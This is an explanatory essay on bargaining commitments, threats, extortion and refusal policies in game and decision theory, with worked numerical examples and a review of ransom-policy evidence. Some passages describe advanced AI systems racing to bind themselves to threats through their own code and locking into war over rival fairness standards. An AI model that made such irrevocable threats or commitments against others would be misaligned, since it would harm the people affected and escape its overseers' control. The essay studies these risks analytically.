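Vincent Crawford (1982) studied bargainers who can back down but suffer a penalty if they do. Each tries to commit to a demand and only afterwards learns how large its penalty would be. In the example, a bargainer who backs down from 60 to 40 while the other stands firm gets 40 minus the penalty. If the penalty is above 40, it would rather get nothing. If each side has a 30% chance of such a high penalty, at least 9% of clashes will end without an agreement. Both bargainers may have been right to try to commit, given what they knew.

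Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) found that unreliable commitments can make conflict unavoidable. In their model, each side can pay a small fee to attempt a commitment before negotiating, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. Suppose q is 0.8, each attempt is a claim to the full 100, and the two sides split it equally if neither is committed. A bargainer who makes the attempt has a 16% chance of being the only one to succeed and getting 100, and a 4% chance of getting 50 because both fail, for an average of 16 + 2 = 18 before the fee. One who doesn't try gets 50 only when the other fails, for an average of 10.

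Both bargainers therefore try to commit to claiming everything, and 64% of the time both succeed and get nothing. If one bargainer's claim succeeds, the other would get nothing by giving way, and so loses nothing by having made a rival claim. If commitments always succeeded, a bargainer who was sure the other would claim everything would give in and save the fee. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that the result also depends on bargainers being able to attempt commitments only before negotiations begin.

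If commitments can wear off, conflict may delay agreement without preventing it. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model bargaining in which commitments end at random times and uncommitted negotiators can make new ones. The two sides begin with incompatible positions and settle when one of the commitments ends. Settlements are more equal when commitments wear off faster.

Other assumptions lead to less conflict. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* also assumes that concessions are costly, but finds that bargainers agree at once if they know each other well enough to renegotiate bad outcomes. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that with more than two bargainers, when a proposal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which they waste some of what they could have shared. Under majority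 rule no such equilibrium exists, probably because the others can leave a stubborn bargainer out of the deal.

In the standard example, a commitment to carry out the threat clashes with a commitment to refuse. If the threatener doesn't see the target's commitment in time and commits too, the target loses 100 instead of 40. So if the threatener would otherwise be sure to commit, the target should commit only if it thinks there is more than a 0.6 chance that the threatener will notice before committing itself.

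A target who puts this chance at 0.7 will therefore bind itself. If the threatener assumes that a target who shows no commitment hasn't made one, there is a 0.3 chance that both end up bound and the threatener does the harm. A threatener who understood the target's reasoning would suspect a hidden commitment and hold back. So this kind of disaster requires a mistake about what the other side knows or has done, though the mistake may be easy to make.

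### Holding out against someone who may be stubborn

Bargainers who aren't committed to their demands may still hold out for a long time if each thinks the other might be committed. In the chain-store models, only one side had a reputation for toughness to protect, whereas both sides do in Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's (2000) model. Each bargainer has a small chance of being a stubborn type who never accepts less than a certain share, and ordinary bargainers can pretend to be stubborn.

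Suppose both sides demand 60 out of 100, each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is stubborn, and each day of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 1%. A bargainer that concedes today gets 40. If it waits a day, it loses 0.4 but gains 20 if the other concedes that day. It is therefore indifferent between conceding and waiting when the other has a 2% chance of conceding that day. In equilibrium, ordinary bargainers concede at random, at a rate that keeps each side's overall chance of conceding at 2% a day.

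As the days pass without a concession, each bargainer becomes more convinced that the other is stubborn. After about 230 days, both are certain, because any ordinary bargainer would have conceded by then. Ordinary bargainers average 40 each, the same as if they had conceded on the first day. They could have had 50 each by splitting the 100 at once, so the delay wastes about as much as they were fighting over.

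A bargainer gains from a stronger reputation for stubbornness. If the first bargainer has a 4% chance of being stubborn and the second only 1%, there is a 75% chance that the second concedes immediately. Overall, the first bargainer averages 55, while the second still averages 40. If the second doesn't concede immediately, the first's estimate of the chance that the second is stubborn rises to 4%, and the two hold out on equal terms.

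The harm in this model is the delay itself, so the model fits a strike better than a blackmailer's single act of publication. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe strikes, lawsuits and wars as bargaining failures. Strikers carry out their threat a day at a time, and each day of lost wages is evidence that they might be willing to go on. Two ordinary bargainers would both do better if they could prove at the same moment that they were ordinary, but neither wants to go first.

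### Commitment races

In the models so far, the bargainers commit at fixed times. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that if they can choose when to commit, they may commit much too early.

His argument concerns agents who care only about the future consequences of their choices and ignore how their options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they make a threat whenever they expect to gain from it, and "cowards" because they give in to a credible threat unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. Each therefore wants to commit first. In the division of 100, a bargainer who visibly commits to demanding 60 before the other chooses gets 60 and leaves the other with 40.

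An agent commits first if the other side learns of its commitment before choosing. Clock time matters only indirectly, since even a commitment made a year ago has no effect on somebody who hasn't learned of it. An agent that studies its opponent may discover a commitment that it then has to accept, which it can avoid by binding itself before it looks. Thinking also takes time, so the pressure to commit first leads agents to commit before they have thought carefully about what to commit to.

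Kokotajlo describes two advanced AI systems that both resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

The two standards can clash. Suppose two agents can divide 100, but the second has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two thirds of the most it could get, or about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first agent insists on 67 and the second on 50, their demands add up to 117 and can't both be met, even though each agent is following a respectable theory of fairness and neither set out to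 exploit the other.

Kokotajlo thinks the problem could be worse among AI systems than among people. AI systems could bind themselves through their own code, and some might be hard to retaliate against or care little about their reputations. He presents these as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and says he isn't certain the problem is big. The essay contains no formal model or experiment, so it gives a reason to worry about such races but doesn't show how common they would be.

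### Committing without looking

If agents give in only to commitments they know about, refusing to look can be a strategy. Suppose the first bargainer commits to 60 and announces it in a message. A second bargainer who reads the message will settle for 40. If the first bargainer knows that the second never reads messages, committing early no longer gives it any influence. It has to guess what the second will demand, as in a game where neither sees the other's choice. If the first thinks there is more than a 0.2 chance that the second will demand 60, it should demand only 40.

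A target can protect itself from a threat in the same way, by making sure that demands can't reach it. It can't comply with a demand it never receives, so a threatener who knows this would only lose 10 by binding itself to carry out the threat. The protection may fail if the threatener doesn't know. For example, a blackmailer who wrongly assumes that his letters are being read may publish after getting no answer.

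It can also be hard for a target to keep avoiding reading demands. Once a threatener is committed to carrying out a threat, the target would do better to read the demand and pay 40 than to ignore it and lose 100. A threatener who expects the target to read it eventually will make the threat anyway. The target therefore needs a way to commit itself to staying ignorant, and as with any other commitment, the threatener must be able to see it.

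Ignorance has other drawbacks. A borrower who throws away all letters from the lender escapes bluffs but may miss a genuine warning and lose the house. Ignorance also rules out useful agreements, since a bargainer who reads nothing can't learn that the other side has offered to compromise. Two bargainers who both refuse to look are no better off than if neither had thought of refusing, because their demands may still clash.

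### Would better reasoners race?

One objection to Kokotajlo is that intelligent agents would foresee the disaster and make better commitments. He answers that each agent still gains by committing earlier, even though all of them would be better off if everyone waited. The agents may also be less capable when they commit than when they face the consequences.

The division of 100 suggests that both views are partly right. If neither side can see what the other has done, demanding 60 is worthwhile only if the chance that the other does the same is below 0.2. If each side also loses 50 in a clash, the limit falls to 0.1. The more an agent expects others to race to commit, the less reason it has to race itself. Good reasoners would therefore clash less often than careless ones, and less often still when more was at stake. But in the mixed equilibrium they would still clash sometimes, without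 either making an error.

They could do better with a shared rule, such as giving 60 to whoever committed first. But they would have to agree on who was first, and the rule would reward committing quickly. Agents could also refuse to reward commitments that others made in order to exploit them. That would remove the incentive to race to commit, but they would have to give up the purely forward-looking behaviour that Kokotajlo assumes.

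Another suggestion is to delay the moment at which commitments become binding. A proposed protocol called Boomerang would have agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, that records the order. Each commitment would work as follows:

1. The agent publishes the commitment, which remains tentative for a fixed period.
2. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. Others can check the decision later but can't read it yet.
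3. An agent whose period ends later can make its decision depend on the decision of one whose period ends earlier.
4. When the periods have ended, the agents reveal their decisions, and the system enforces them.

If one bargainer publishes a demand for 60 and the other does the same a second later, they have time to notice the clash. The other bargainer can decide to withdraw its demand if the first keeps its own, which gives (60, 40) instead of (0, 0). Anyone who learns the first bargainer's decision in advance can cancel the commitment, so that the first bargainer can't restart the race by announcing its decision early.

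The protocol would prevent many accidental clashes, but the agents would still race to publish first. The second bargainer could also keep its demand for 60, hoping the first will back down. More seriously, the protocol works only if agents can't easily bind themselves elsewhere, because a bargainer who can commit immediately outside the system has an advantage over everyone who waits.

A tentative period might also encourage threats. In the standard example, a threatener who can't see whether the target is committed needs at least a 0.2 chance of compliance before binding itself. With a tentative period, it can publish a threat and withdraw it if the target has already published a refusal. This removes most of the risk for both the threatener and the target. Targets would then have a reason to publish their refusals before anyone threatened them.

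## Whether to carry out a failed threat, and whether to give in to one

If the target refuses, a threatener that relied on a firm intention must decide whether to carry out the threat, unlike one that left execution to a machine. The intention may have been worth forming but no longer be worth acting on. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational agent would act on it, mostly with nuclear deterrence in mind. Targets have a similar problem, because a reputation for refusing threats may benefit them, but a target that refuses a committed threatener loses more than it would have lost by complying.

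### Intending what it would be wrong to do

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Bluffing would probably fail, because leaks or spies would expose it. If the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because doing so would kill millions of innocent people.

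Kavka concludes that it would be right to form the intention and wrong to act on it. This contradicts a principle that most moral philosophers had taken for granted, that intending to do what you know is wrong is itself wrong. Kavka thinks the principle holds for ordinary intentions because they matter mainly through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the threatened act never happens.

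A rational and morally good agent, however, couldn't form this intention. It would see conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a rational agent's intentions have to fit its view of the reasons. Such an agent could vow to retaliate, but Kavka counts that only as trying to form the intention. The agent might therefore have a duty to corrupt itself, for example through re-education that would make it vengeful. Strategists had already suggested handing retaliation to a machine or to someone known to want revenge, and Kavka adds the option of handing it to one's own future self.

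Kavka's claim that the intention could be right depends on the moral assumption that when enough lives are at stake, an agent should do what has the best expected consequences, provided this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to make oneself willing to kill the innocent will reject that assumption. Kavka accepts that few real cases fit his definition, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative. His argument that a rational agent can't form the intention doesn't depend on a moral assumption, and it applies just as well to a blackmailer who would lose 10 by publishing.

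Kavka later isolated that part in the toxin puzzle. A rich man offers you a million dollars if he can tell at midnight tonight that you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thought you couldn't rationally form the intention, because you know that in the morning you will have no reason to drink.

### Does a rational intention make the act rational?

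The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984, in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, that it can be rational to carry out a failed threat. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his reasoning, which in outline goes as follows:

1. Forming the intention to execute gives the threatener a higher expected payoff than not forming it, so forming it is rational.
2. A rational agent can't intend to do something that it would be irrational to do.
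3. Execution must therefore be rational too, provided that nothing has changed except that the threat has failed.

In the standard example, a threatener that expects compliance with probability 0.5 gains 15 on average by making a sincere threat. On Gauthier's view, it should make the threat and, if the target refuses, carry it out and lose 10. He holds that rational agents choose their dispositions for the effects of having them, and that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was worth adopting.

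In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis accepts that an agent may be right to form the intention to retaliate, but argues that retaliating may still be wrong. Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis saw no contradiction, because forming the intention and retaliating are different acts with different effects, though he found it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one.

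Lewis explains less well how an agent that shares his view could come to have the intention. He suggests it would have to implant in itself a desire to do the harm. He also denies that the paradox is a guide to actual American nuclear policy, and thinks philosophers who bring it into that debate are doing mischief.

The philosopher Mark Vorobej raised an objection while granting Gauthier's rule about dispositions. Before the target replies, the threatener does best to be disposed to carry out the threat. After a refusal, the threat can no longer gain anything, so the threatener does best to be disposed to back down. A threatener that always adopts the most useful disposition would therefore switch and not carry out the threat, and a target that foresees this will refuse. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*.

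Gauthier could reply that the threatener should have become the kind of agent that stands by its dispositions. But once the target refuses, the threatener would also do better to stop being that kind of agent. If it can't change, its threat is credible, but it carries the threat out because it can't do otherwise, as a machine would. The objection seems decisive against the 1984 argument.

MacIntosh concludes that the threatener should change what it wants. If it came to value punishing a refusal at more than 10, it would have an ordinary reason to execute the threat and no reason to change back, because it would judge by its new preferences. This makes execution rational by altering the payoffs, much as anger does. Lewis suspected that acting on such a desire, when it clashes with the agent's others, is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies one desire at the expense of the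 rest. The threatener must also be able to change its preferences more or less at will, and the target must be able to see that it has.

### Gauthier's second theory

Ten years later Gauthier gave up his defence of deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) proposes that an agent should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had made no commitment.

Gauthier illustrates this with two farmers. One needs help with the harvest next week, and the other needs help the week after. The first promises to return the favour, though he is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by keeping his word. Even if he keeps it, he is better off than if he had harvested alone, so on Gauthier's rule he should help. In a second story, the farmers share a lane. One plans to stop maintaining it, and the other threatens to stop as well. If the threat fails, carrying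 it out leaves the threatener with a ruined lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone. He would have been better off making no threat, so he shouldn't carry it out.

Under the rule, you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The threatener in the standard example should not carry out its threat, because doing so would leave it with -10, and it would have had 0 by staying silent. Gauthier had come to think that the threatener learns from a refusal that it was wrong to believe the threat was its best course of action, and that carrying out the threat anyway would ignore that knowledge. The farmer who receives help doesn't learn that he was wrong, because his promise has worked as he hoped.

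The rule also prevents some useful promises. Gauthier describes a case in which returning a neighbour's help would give you 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while you get 5 if neither helps. A promise to help whatever happens is worth 6.4 to you on average. But when returning the help would give you 0, keeping the promise would leave you worse off than if you had never made it, so under the rule you should break it. Your neighbour gets 10 if you return the help, 0 if you don't, and 9 if neither helps. A promise you will keep only with probability 0.8 is worth 8 to him, so he declines. You get 5 and he gets 9, whereas an unconditional promise would have given you 6.4 on average and him 10.

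Gauthier's remedy was to let agents commit to general policies. Suppose a threatener makes ten threats like the one in the standard example, and seven targets comply. If it carries out the other three threats, it finishes with 280 - 30 = 250, more than the 0 it would have had without the policy. Carrying out each failed threat is then rational as part of the policy.

A threat with a positive expected value can still be irrational to carry out. Suppose the target will comply with probability 0.99, and carrying out the threat would leave the threatener 1,000 worse off. The threat is worth 29.6 on average, but carrying it out would wipe out everything the policy had earned. Doing so would therefore be irrational, which means the threatener could not make the threat sincerely. Gauthier calls such threats apocalyptic. A threat of all-out nuclear retaliation seems to be one.

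The remedy has much the same weakness as the theory it was meant to repair. When the tenth target refuses, the threatener already has what the earlier targets paid, and it will be 10 better off if it backs down. If later targets are watching, it may have a reason to carry out the threat to protect its reputation, but that is an ordinary reason and needs no new theory of rationality. If nobody is watching, the policy's past success doesn't make the harm any more useful. MacIntosh makes the same complaint about promises, arguing that once the neighbour has helped, it becomes more profitable to intend to cheat him.

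### The threat-fulfiller and the threat-ignorer

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which both sides have made themselves unable to reconsider. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and by threatening to set it off he forces the other to work for him. She can't escape by killing him, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly enters a secret number.

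The threatened woman can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who refuses every threat whatever the consequences. The man threatening her can see that she has changed, so he has no reason to continue. Her change is rational because it is very likely to free her and carries only a small risk.

Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, as she is now disposed to do, and he sets off the bomb. Parfit held that it was rational for her to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it, since she knew that refusing would kill them both and giving in would lose her only a coconut. He reached the same conclusion about people who carry out disastrous threats.

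Gauthier rejects this way of dividing up the question. He thinks a theory must be mistaken if it tells people to make themselves irrational to get what they want when another theory would let them get it by reasoning well. But he and Parfit agree on much of what matters for predicting behaviour. Both think an agent can gain from being disposed to do something that will be against its interests when the time comes, but only if others believe it has that disposition. On both Parfit's and Lewis's accounts, an agent that can still reconsider and cares only about what happens next will not carry out a failed threat. If an agent does carry one out, something has stopped it from reconsidering or changed what it cares about.

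### How decision theories treat a target

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose effects it expects to be best, taking as fixed whatever the act can't influence. A target that follows the theory gives in to a committed threatener, because refusing can't undo a threat that has already arrived, and losing 40 is better than losing 100. If the target could visibly bind itself beforehand to refuse, then under the theory it should do so, but without a way to bind itself it will give in.

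Some proposed decision theories don't need the device. Under updateless decision theory, first put forward by Wei Dai, an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Under functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent should choose as if it were settling what its decision procedure will do wherever that procedure appears, including in other agents' predictions.

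Suppose threateners correctly predict what a target will do nine times in ten. They threaten it only if they expect it to comply, and they always carry out the threat if it refuses. A target that always complies faces a threat nine times in ten and loses 36 on average. A target that always refuses faces a threat only when the threatener predicts wrongly, and loses 10 on average. Refusing is the better policy as long as threateners are right more than about 71% of the time.

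If a threat arrives anyway, the updateless target still refuses and loses 100. Parfit would call this irrational, for the same reason as in the coconut case. Defenders of the theory answer that agents who would refuse are seldom threatened.

Refusing makes sense only when the danger depends on how the target would respond. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that rolled down a hill by itself, because it would have rolled however drivers respond. If somebody pushed it to make the driver swerve, a driver following the policy of refusing would not swerve. Threateners therefore have a reason to make the danger look as if it doesn't depend on the target's response, for instance by sending a representative who has no authority to negotiate. The target has to judge why the danger arose, which again requires establishing what the other side would have done otherwise.

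The updateless approach also applies to the threatener. If the threatener puts the chance of compliance above its break-even probability, it will adopt a policy of making the threat and carrying it out if the target refuses, and it will stick to that policy after a refusal. Gauthier defended this behaviour in 1984 but later abandoned that view.

### How often a target can afford to give in

A refusal policy is a target's standing rule for how often, and to which threats, it gives in. It doesn't have to be a rule of always refusing. Threats stay unprofitable as long as the target complies no more often than the threatener's break-even probability, which is 0.2 in the standard example. In terms of the demand and the cost of execution:

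```
highest safe probability of compliance  =  E / (D + E)

D = what the threatener gains if the target complies
E = what execution costs the threatener
```

If the target complies with probability 0.2, the threatener is indifferent between making the threat and not making it, so the target should comply slightly less often. If a threat comes anyway, perhaps by mistake, the target loses about 88 on average, instead of the 100 it would lose by never complying. The target saves more when carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener more, as the table shows for a demand of 40 and a harm of 100.

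| Threatener's cost of execution | Highest safe probability of compliance | Target's average loss if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 98.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 88 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 360 | 0.9 | 46 |

The idea comes from a rule that Yudkowsky proposed for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who thinks an equal split is fair could reject every offer below $5, but would then get nothing from a proposer who offers $4. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts $4 with a probability just under 5/6, and so still gets $4 most of the time. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, which averages to just under $5, and would have done better to offer an equal split. The responder accepts an offer of $1 with a probability just under 5/9.

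The rule makes a clash between two ideas of fairness less destructive. In the earlier example, two agents dividing 100 could not agree because their theories of fairness committed one to 67 and the other to 50. If the second agent instead accepted the demand for 67 just under three times in four, the first would average slightly less than 50 by insisting on it. About a quarter of the time, they would still fail to agree.

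Chicken works the same way. Two drivers head towards each other. In this example, each gets 2 from the fair outcome, 5 from going straight while the other swerves, and −100 from a crash. A driver facing one committed to going straight can swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, which is less than 2, so committing was a mistake even though the two crash only 3% of the time.

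These calculations depend on several assumptions, some of which often fail. One is that the threatener executes the threat after every refusal. A bluffer who walks away instead loses nothing, so any chance of compliance makes bluffing profitable. If the target complies with a fifth of all threats without checking which are genuine, each bluff earns 8 on average. Another assumption is that the target knows the threatener's payoffs. If it believes that the threatener loses 40 by executing, when the real loss is 10, it will comply half the time, and a threat will bring in 15 on average. A target that knows nothing about those payoffs is safest if it always refuses.

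The chance to make a second offer can also reward an unfair first one. Suppose a proposer in a $10 ultimatum game offers $1, and the responder accepts about half the time. If the proposer can offer an equal split after each refusal, it averages about $7, compared with $5 for offering an equal split at the start. The responder can prevent this by refusing every better offer that follows an unfair one, but it would then lose some good deals, because people sometimes improve their offers after learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought.

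The target also has to stick to the random choice. If the draw comes up "refuse" and the threat is genuine, the target would rather draw again and lose only 40. A threatener that expects this will treat the target as one that always pays. Drawing in public could help, as could a record of how often the target has refused.

Finally, threateners often can't tell targets apart, so each target that gives in makes threats against the others more likely. If a tenth of the targets in the standard example always comply, threats become profitable once the others comply with a probability above 0.11. If a quarter always comply, threats are profitable even if everyone else always refuses.

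### A threatener can ignore the target's policy

A policy of refusing threats protects a target only if the threatener takes that policy into account. The threatener could instead adopt a policy of making threats, and carrying them out if refused, regardless of the target's policy. A target that is sure it faces such a threatener does best to comply. The table shows what happens when each side chooses its policy before they meet.

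| | Target always refuses | Target always complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatens only targets that would comply** | (0, 0) | (40, -40) |
| **Threatens every target** | (-10, -100) | (40, -40) |

The game has one equilibrium in which the threatener adapts and the target refuses, and another in which the threatener threatens everyone and the target complies. Each side wants the other to adapt. Anthony DiGiovanni discusses this symmetry in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). An updateless target may see that a policy of refusing would deter threats, but an updateless threatener may also see that a policy of ignoring refusals would produce compliance. Their decision theory doesn't determine which of them gives way.

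Better prediction doesn't necessarily stop threats from being carried out. *Research priorities for preventing threats*, a list of open questions about extortion, suggests that agents who could predict each other perfectly might never carry out threats. The threatener would make a threat only if it foresaw that the target would comply, and then it wouldn't need to carry the threat out. But a reader of the list points out that either side can deliberately commit itself without reading the other's program, as bargainers can in a commitment race.

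A starker example is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma sometimes called the nuclear prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. After seeing these choices, either player can destroy them both, and each then loses 100. One player adopts the rule "I will defect, and I will destroy us both unless you cooperate." If the other player takes this rule as fixed, they will cooperate and get 0, which is less than they would get without the threat. If both players adopt the rule, both defect and are destroyed.

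Defenders of refusal reply that a player who never rewards such rules gives nobody a reason to adopt them. They say the same of a rock painted with a demand for $9 of the $10 in the ultimatum game. The rock can't respond to incentives, but whoever put it there can, and that person gains nothing by it if the responder accepts only just over half the time. This is a good reason to refuse when the people who create threats care about how targets respond. But a threatener can argue in the same way that targets will stop refusing once they see that refusal never stops a threat.

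The table has one real asymmetry. Whatever the target's policy, threatening everyone never gives the threatener more than threatening selectively, and it gives less if the target refuses. A threatener who can't influence the target's policy therefore has no reason to threaten everyone. Threatening everyone can be better than threatening selectively only if targets learn of the policy and change their own in response.

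The best policy for an updateless target depends on how many such threateners it expected to meet. Suppose a share b of threateners threaten everyone and the rest avoid targets that refuse. A target that always refuses loses 100b on average, and one that always complies loses 40, so always refusing is better if b is below 0.4. A target that complies just under a fifth of the time loses about 88b, which is better than always complying if b is below about 0.45. Two updateless targets that start with different beliefs about threateners can therefore adopt opposite policies while both applying the theory correctly.

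The decision theory doesn't favour either side, so the outcome depends on other circumstances. Targets have a common interest in making threats unprofitable and may be able to enforce a shared rule of refusal. *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests that illegality is plausibly the most important thing preventing extortion today. Punishment by a third party makes threatening less attractive even when the target gives in, so it can deter a threatener that ignores refusals. Other circumstances favour the threatener, such as when it can show its commitment to many targets who can't coordinate.

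### Evidence from hostages and ransoms

Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, say they don't make concessions to terrorist kidnappers because doing so would encourage more kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, tested this reasoning on three groups of countries that differed in how often they had made concessions. Their statistical model allowed the underlying rate of kidnapping to shift at dates they didn't specify in advance. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

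These effects are large and in the direction the theory predicts, but concessions were not assigned at random. A group that controls territory can hold hostages safely for months, which makes it easier both to win concessions and to kidnap more people. Governments also hide payments, so some successes will be missing from the data. The estimates fit the view that successful kidnappings encourage others, but they don't show how many kidnappings a government would prevent by announcing that it won't pay.

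Other researchers have found less support for such announcements. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017), in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, examined kidnappings of Westerners since 2001 and found no clear sign that kidnappers disproportionately took citizens of countries that paid ransoms. Jihadist groups released about four in five of their hostages from continental Europe, where several governments were widely reported to pay, but only about one in four Americans. Brian Jenkins (2018), reviewing the American policy for the RAND Corporation, also found little convincing evidence that it deters kidnappings. Comparisons between nationalities are imperfect evidence, because they also depend on who travels to dangerous places and which groups operate there.

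The findings may be compatible. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can and learn their nationality afterwards, ransoms paid by some countries make it profitable to kidnap any foreigner. A government that refuses to pay then does little to protect its citizens from capture, and makes those who are captured less likely to come home. Its refusal still lowers the average return from kidnapping, but other countries' citizens share that benefit.

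Kidnappers also have to seize and hold a hostage whether or not anyone pays, and the simple bound leaves out this cost. If it is 5 in the standard example, targets can comply with a probability of up to 0.3 before threats become profitable. Better protection for travellers raises the cost, so it deters kidnapping even if payment policies stay the same.

Some groups, however, gain from carrying out the threat. When the Islamic State killed American hostages on video in 2014, it received worldwide publicity. If the group valued that publicity more than the hostages and anything else it lost by killing them, then E was negative, and the group would have gained from kidnapping Americans even under a policy of never paying.

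## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

Refusing threats and threatening everyone are both policies that work only if the other side adapts. Commitments can also refer to each other. An agent can bind itself to one action if the other side has made a certain commitment, and to another if it hasn't.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose two players simultaneously submit computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing an action. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

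In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, without the option of destroying both players, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes a program, due to Preston McAfee, that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection, and so gets at most 1.

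In a repeated game, a player can cheat once before the other responds. Here the program detects the change before acting, so neither player gains by cheating, even if they never meet again.

Comparing texts is crude, since two programs that behave identically but differ by one space would defect against each other. No program can predict what every other program will do. But *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) points out that a threatener doesn't need to make such predictions. It can dictate the exact text the target must adopt and check only for that text.

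The method works for extortion too. Change the standard example so that two programs act at the same moment. The threatener's program decides whether to do the harm, and the target's decides whether to hand over the 40. If both happen, the payoffs are (30, -140). Now suppose both agents hand in this text:

```
If the other program is identical to this one:
    the threatener does no harm, and the target pays 40.
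Otherwise:
    the threatener does the harm, and the target pays nothing.
```

The result is (40, -40). A target that submits any other program suffers the harm and gets at most -100. A threatener that submits any other program receives no payment and gets at most 0. Neither can gain by changing its program, so this is a program equilibrium. But many other second lines would also give an equilibrium, as the table shows.

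| What happens if the programs match | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| No harm, and the target pays nothing | (0, 0) |
| No harm, and the target pays half the time | (20, -20) |
| No harm, and the target always pays | (40, -40) |
| Harm half the time, and the target always pays | (35, -90) |

In the last case, the target pays in full and still suffers the harm half the time. It pays because any other program would make the harm certain.

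Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet (2010) proved a general result of this kind, the commitment folk theorem. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes such theorems as showing that conditional commitments can support any payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself on its own. In the example, the threatener can guarantee itself 0 and the target -100. The theorem resembles the folk theorem for endlessly repeated games, but it doesn't require repetition or patient players.

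When only one side can commit to a rule, as in Harrenstein and colleagues' procedure, that side chooses the outcome it likes best. When both sides can commit, peace, an even split and extortion are all equilibria, and so are outcomes that are bad for everyone. So knowing that two agents can make such commitments doesn't tell us who will pay whom.

An equilibrium also requires each player to have the right expectations about the other's program. DiGiovanni and colleagues show what can happen when those expectations are wrong, with an example in which two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting. The payoffs of the people they represent depend on the time slot each assistant picks.

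| | Second picks slot 1 | Second picks slot 2 | Second picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First picks slot 1** | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **First picks slot 2** | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 0) |
| **First picks slot 3** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Each side might expect the other to use a program that picks its own side's favourite slot unless it faces a program with a fixed choice, in which case it accepts that choice. The best reply to such a program is one that always picks your own favourite slot. If both sides reason this way, they submit two inflexible programs and fail to meet. Either program could read the other, but neither contains any instruction to respond to what it reads.

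### Threats against other commitments

Landis and Schwartzbach study agents who commit one after another. In their model, a commitment is absolute if the agent can't revoke it and can make it depend on the content of other agents' commitments. They have in mind smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can read and that their creators can't control after publishing them.

One side can commit to punishing the other for making a commitment. New British prime ministers write secret letters telling the commanders of nuclear submarines what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy that can read the letter and has already committed to attacking if it orders retaliation. Ordering retaliation would normally deter an attack, but here it would cause one. Forbidding retaliation would leave the country undefended, so the prime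 minister has no good choice.

With three agents, the order of commitments can decide whether a threat works. The next tree has the same structure as one of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples. Only the ranking of outcomes matters, so 4 stands for an agent's best outcome and 1 for its worst. The payoffs are listed in the order threatener, target, target's ally.

```
Threatener
├─ goes left
│  Ally
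│  ├─ goes left .................. (2, 3, 2)
│  └─ goes right ................. (1, 1, 3)
└─ goes right
   Target
   ├─ goes left .................. (3, 4, 4)
   └─ goes right ................. (4, 2, 1)
```

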